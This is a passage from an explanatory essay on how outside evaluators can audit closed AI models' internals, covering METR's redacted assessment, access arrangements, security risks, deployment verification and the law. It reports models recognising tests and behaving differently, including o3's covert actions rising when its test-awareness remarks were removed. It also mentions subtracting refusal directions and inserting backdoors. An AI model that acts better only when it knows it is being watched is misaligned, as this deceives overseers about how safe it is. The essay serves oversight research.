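The most detailed precedent for an outside audit based on confidential evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and took no payment.

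METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data and redact anything that wasn't public. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers go faster. METR listed the important evidence in a table showing what it could and couldn't discuss.

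The access revealed information that public readers couldn't have known. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and noting that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

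Nobody else can repeat the analysis from what METR published. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and its team was not unanimous on the main estimate. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same documents might have reached a different estimate.

The terms of such audits vary. For a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team has six people, with company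 computers and desks, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

An auditor who checked the Mythos claim this way might report that a new detector found unspoken recognition in 5–9% of turns, without disclosing the layer or the prompts. Readers would learn that a second group agreed with Anthropic, but they couldn't look for a flaw that both groups missed. METR's assessment is also a precedent only for how to publish such work. The team studied records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models, so it ran no experiments on activations.

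### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Who chooses the experiments | What leaves the building | Can a second team repeat the work? | What it could show about the Mythos claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Anyone | The whole model, permanently | Yes, with enough hardware | Both rates and the effect on behaviour |
| Developer-run interface | The researcher, within the developer's rules | Short numerical results | Yes, while the version stays available | Both rates and the effect on behaviour, if the rules allow steering |
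| Secured environment | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | Reviewed results | Only under a new agreement | The same, with newly trained tools |
| Government evaluator | The agency | Whatever the agency publishes | Another agency could, if it gets access | The same, plus false alarms in real use |
| Redacted report | The auditor, though the company can decline requests | Conclusions and some of the evidence | Not from the report alone | Whether the auditor agrees with the company |

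The developer-run interface offers the best balance for this claim because the experiment is small, the researcher can plan it in advance, and the output is short. Several teams could also try different detectors on the same model version, which none of the more secretive arrangements makes easy. A secured environment would be better for finding out why two detectors disagree.

### The case for equal access

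Apollo Research and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, argue for access parity. Under this principle, outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer shows that outside evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

Their main argument is that an evaluator who sees only outputs can't distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well because it has recognised the test. When Apollo Research and OpenAI deleted o3's remarks about being tested, covert actions became more common. Inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both tests required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary access doesn't allow.

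Apollo Research and AVERI also want developers to provide steerable endpoints, which are versions of a model in which the developer suppresses its recognition of tests so that outsiders can run their own scenarios on it. Outside evaluators could use such an endpoint to find out whether Mythos Preview behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test, but not how often it recognises one. They would also rely on Anthropic's steering directions. If those directions missed some of the recognition, the outsiders' tests would share the flaw with Anthropic's. A proper check would let evaluators supply their own directions.

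Parity on its own could also reward developers who investigate less, because a company that never examines activations would owe outsiders no access to them. Apollo Research and AVERI partly avoid this by also proposing a minimum level of access for all evaluators, which includes raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. They don't specify who would judge a developer's claim that an alternative is just as good. Apollo Research evaluates models for frontier developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends, though that doesn't affect the merits of its argument.

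### The risks for developers

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It prefers to give a few evaluators deep access and have them report their evidence and conclusions. It wants these evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

Hurel and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describe the security concerns in more detail. They consulted 39 experts and had support from Google. They rate permission to read a model's internals as a high theft risk because someone could copy the weights. They consider permission to change the internals the most dangerous kind of access overall because an attacker could insert a backdoor or remove safety controls.

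These ratings group very different actions together. "Reading internals" covers both reading a single activation and reading all the weights. "Changing internals" covers both editing an activation for one run and permanently changing the weights. A backdoor that affects other users requires a permanent change, which an interface for activation experiments doesn't have to allow. For temporary edits, misuse is a bigger concern than backdoors. A user could subtract the direction associated with refusals and ask the model to help with a cyberattack. The developer could prevent much of this by returning only scores, not text, from runs with edited activations.

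Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Many of the incidents they cite, such as the case of a former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets, didn't involve evaluators. Those incidents show that people want to steal AI technology, but not how much the risk grows when a developer gives evaluators access.

Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

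Most of the proposed safeguards are familiar from other industries. They include accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the task requires, logs of every session, hardware security keys and agreements on what evaluators may keep. Each has gaps. Logs may reveal a theft only after it has happened, and a contract doesn't deter a foreign intelligence service that has stolen an evaluator's password. The safeguards also take time from security staff and engineers, which Charnock and colleagues consider one of the two main obstacles. They suggest giving each evaluator one contact person and using standard terms so that companies don't negotiate every evaluation from scratch.

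An interface could take less staff time per experiment than visits, because it would apply the same automatic rules to everyone. But someone would have to build it, and developers have little commercial reason to.

### Whether the examined model is the deployed one

Users learn little from a check on a model's internals if the company deploys a different version, which can happen without any deception. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably during a 20-day pre-release evaluation, and Anthropic ran its own steering experiments on an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

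An evaluator inside the company could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights researchers study with one calculated from the files on the machines that serve customers, but outsiders would have to trust that evaluator. Outsiders could also send the same prompts to the version researchers study and the version customers use, then compare token probabilities if the interface provided them. A clear difference would reveal a substitution, but similar probabilities wouldn't rule one out.

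Cryptography offers a stronger test. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system called FlashProve. The company publishes a commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to a response so that anyone can verify that the committed model produced the response. If evaluators had examined a model with the same commitment, users would know that the findings applied to the model they were using.

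The proofs are expensive. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70–95 times the normal cost. A company wouldn't need to prove every response, however. If it proved one in 1,000, total costs would rise by roughly 7–10%. Suppose it secretly used another model for a share *q* of its responses. The chance that *k* randomly chosen checks would expose this is

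$$1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

If *q* is 1%, 300 checks would catch the company about 95% of the time. This works only if someone outside the company picks which responses to check, after the company has sent them.

A proof of this kind covers the response but not experiments on the activations, so a dishonest developer could still return false readings from its research interface. In principle, the same mathematics could cover the calculation of a probe's score, which would close that gap, but the system Anthropic announced is for responses. Even if the weights match, the product may behave differently because it may add its own instructions, tools and filters.

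### What the law requires

As of December 2026, neither the EU nor California gives independent researchers a general right to examine a closed model's internals. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but doesn't specify who must do the evaluating. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. This is the closest current law comes to a government evaluator with its own powers. The Commission can use Article 92 when a developer has provided too little information or to investigate serious risks, but not for routine replication.

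Developers that sign the Code of Practice also commit to using outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5 makes exceptions if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Charnock and colleagues say that after a model's release, signatories must also let outside evaluators use the version with the fewest safeguards and see its reasoning. That access would be enough to check the 1.1% figure in the Mythos claim, but not the 6.8% figure.

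California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks, and report how much outside evaluators were involved before a release. A company can comply by reporting that it gave evaluators very little access. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the California model.

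US federal law doesn't require developers to give outside evaluators access. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but under the pledge the companies decide how deep the access goes. Apollo Research and AVERI suggest using government purchasing instead, through evaluation standards under the 2026 defence authorisation act. A company would then have to accept deeper testing to sell a model for high-stakes government use.

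The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would go much further. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying their most advanced models, and to hand over material on request, which could include training data and weights. With the weights, government scientists could run any experiment on the models' internals, but the department would also hold copies of some of the industry's most valuable files. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.
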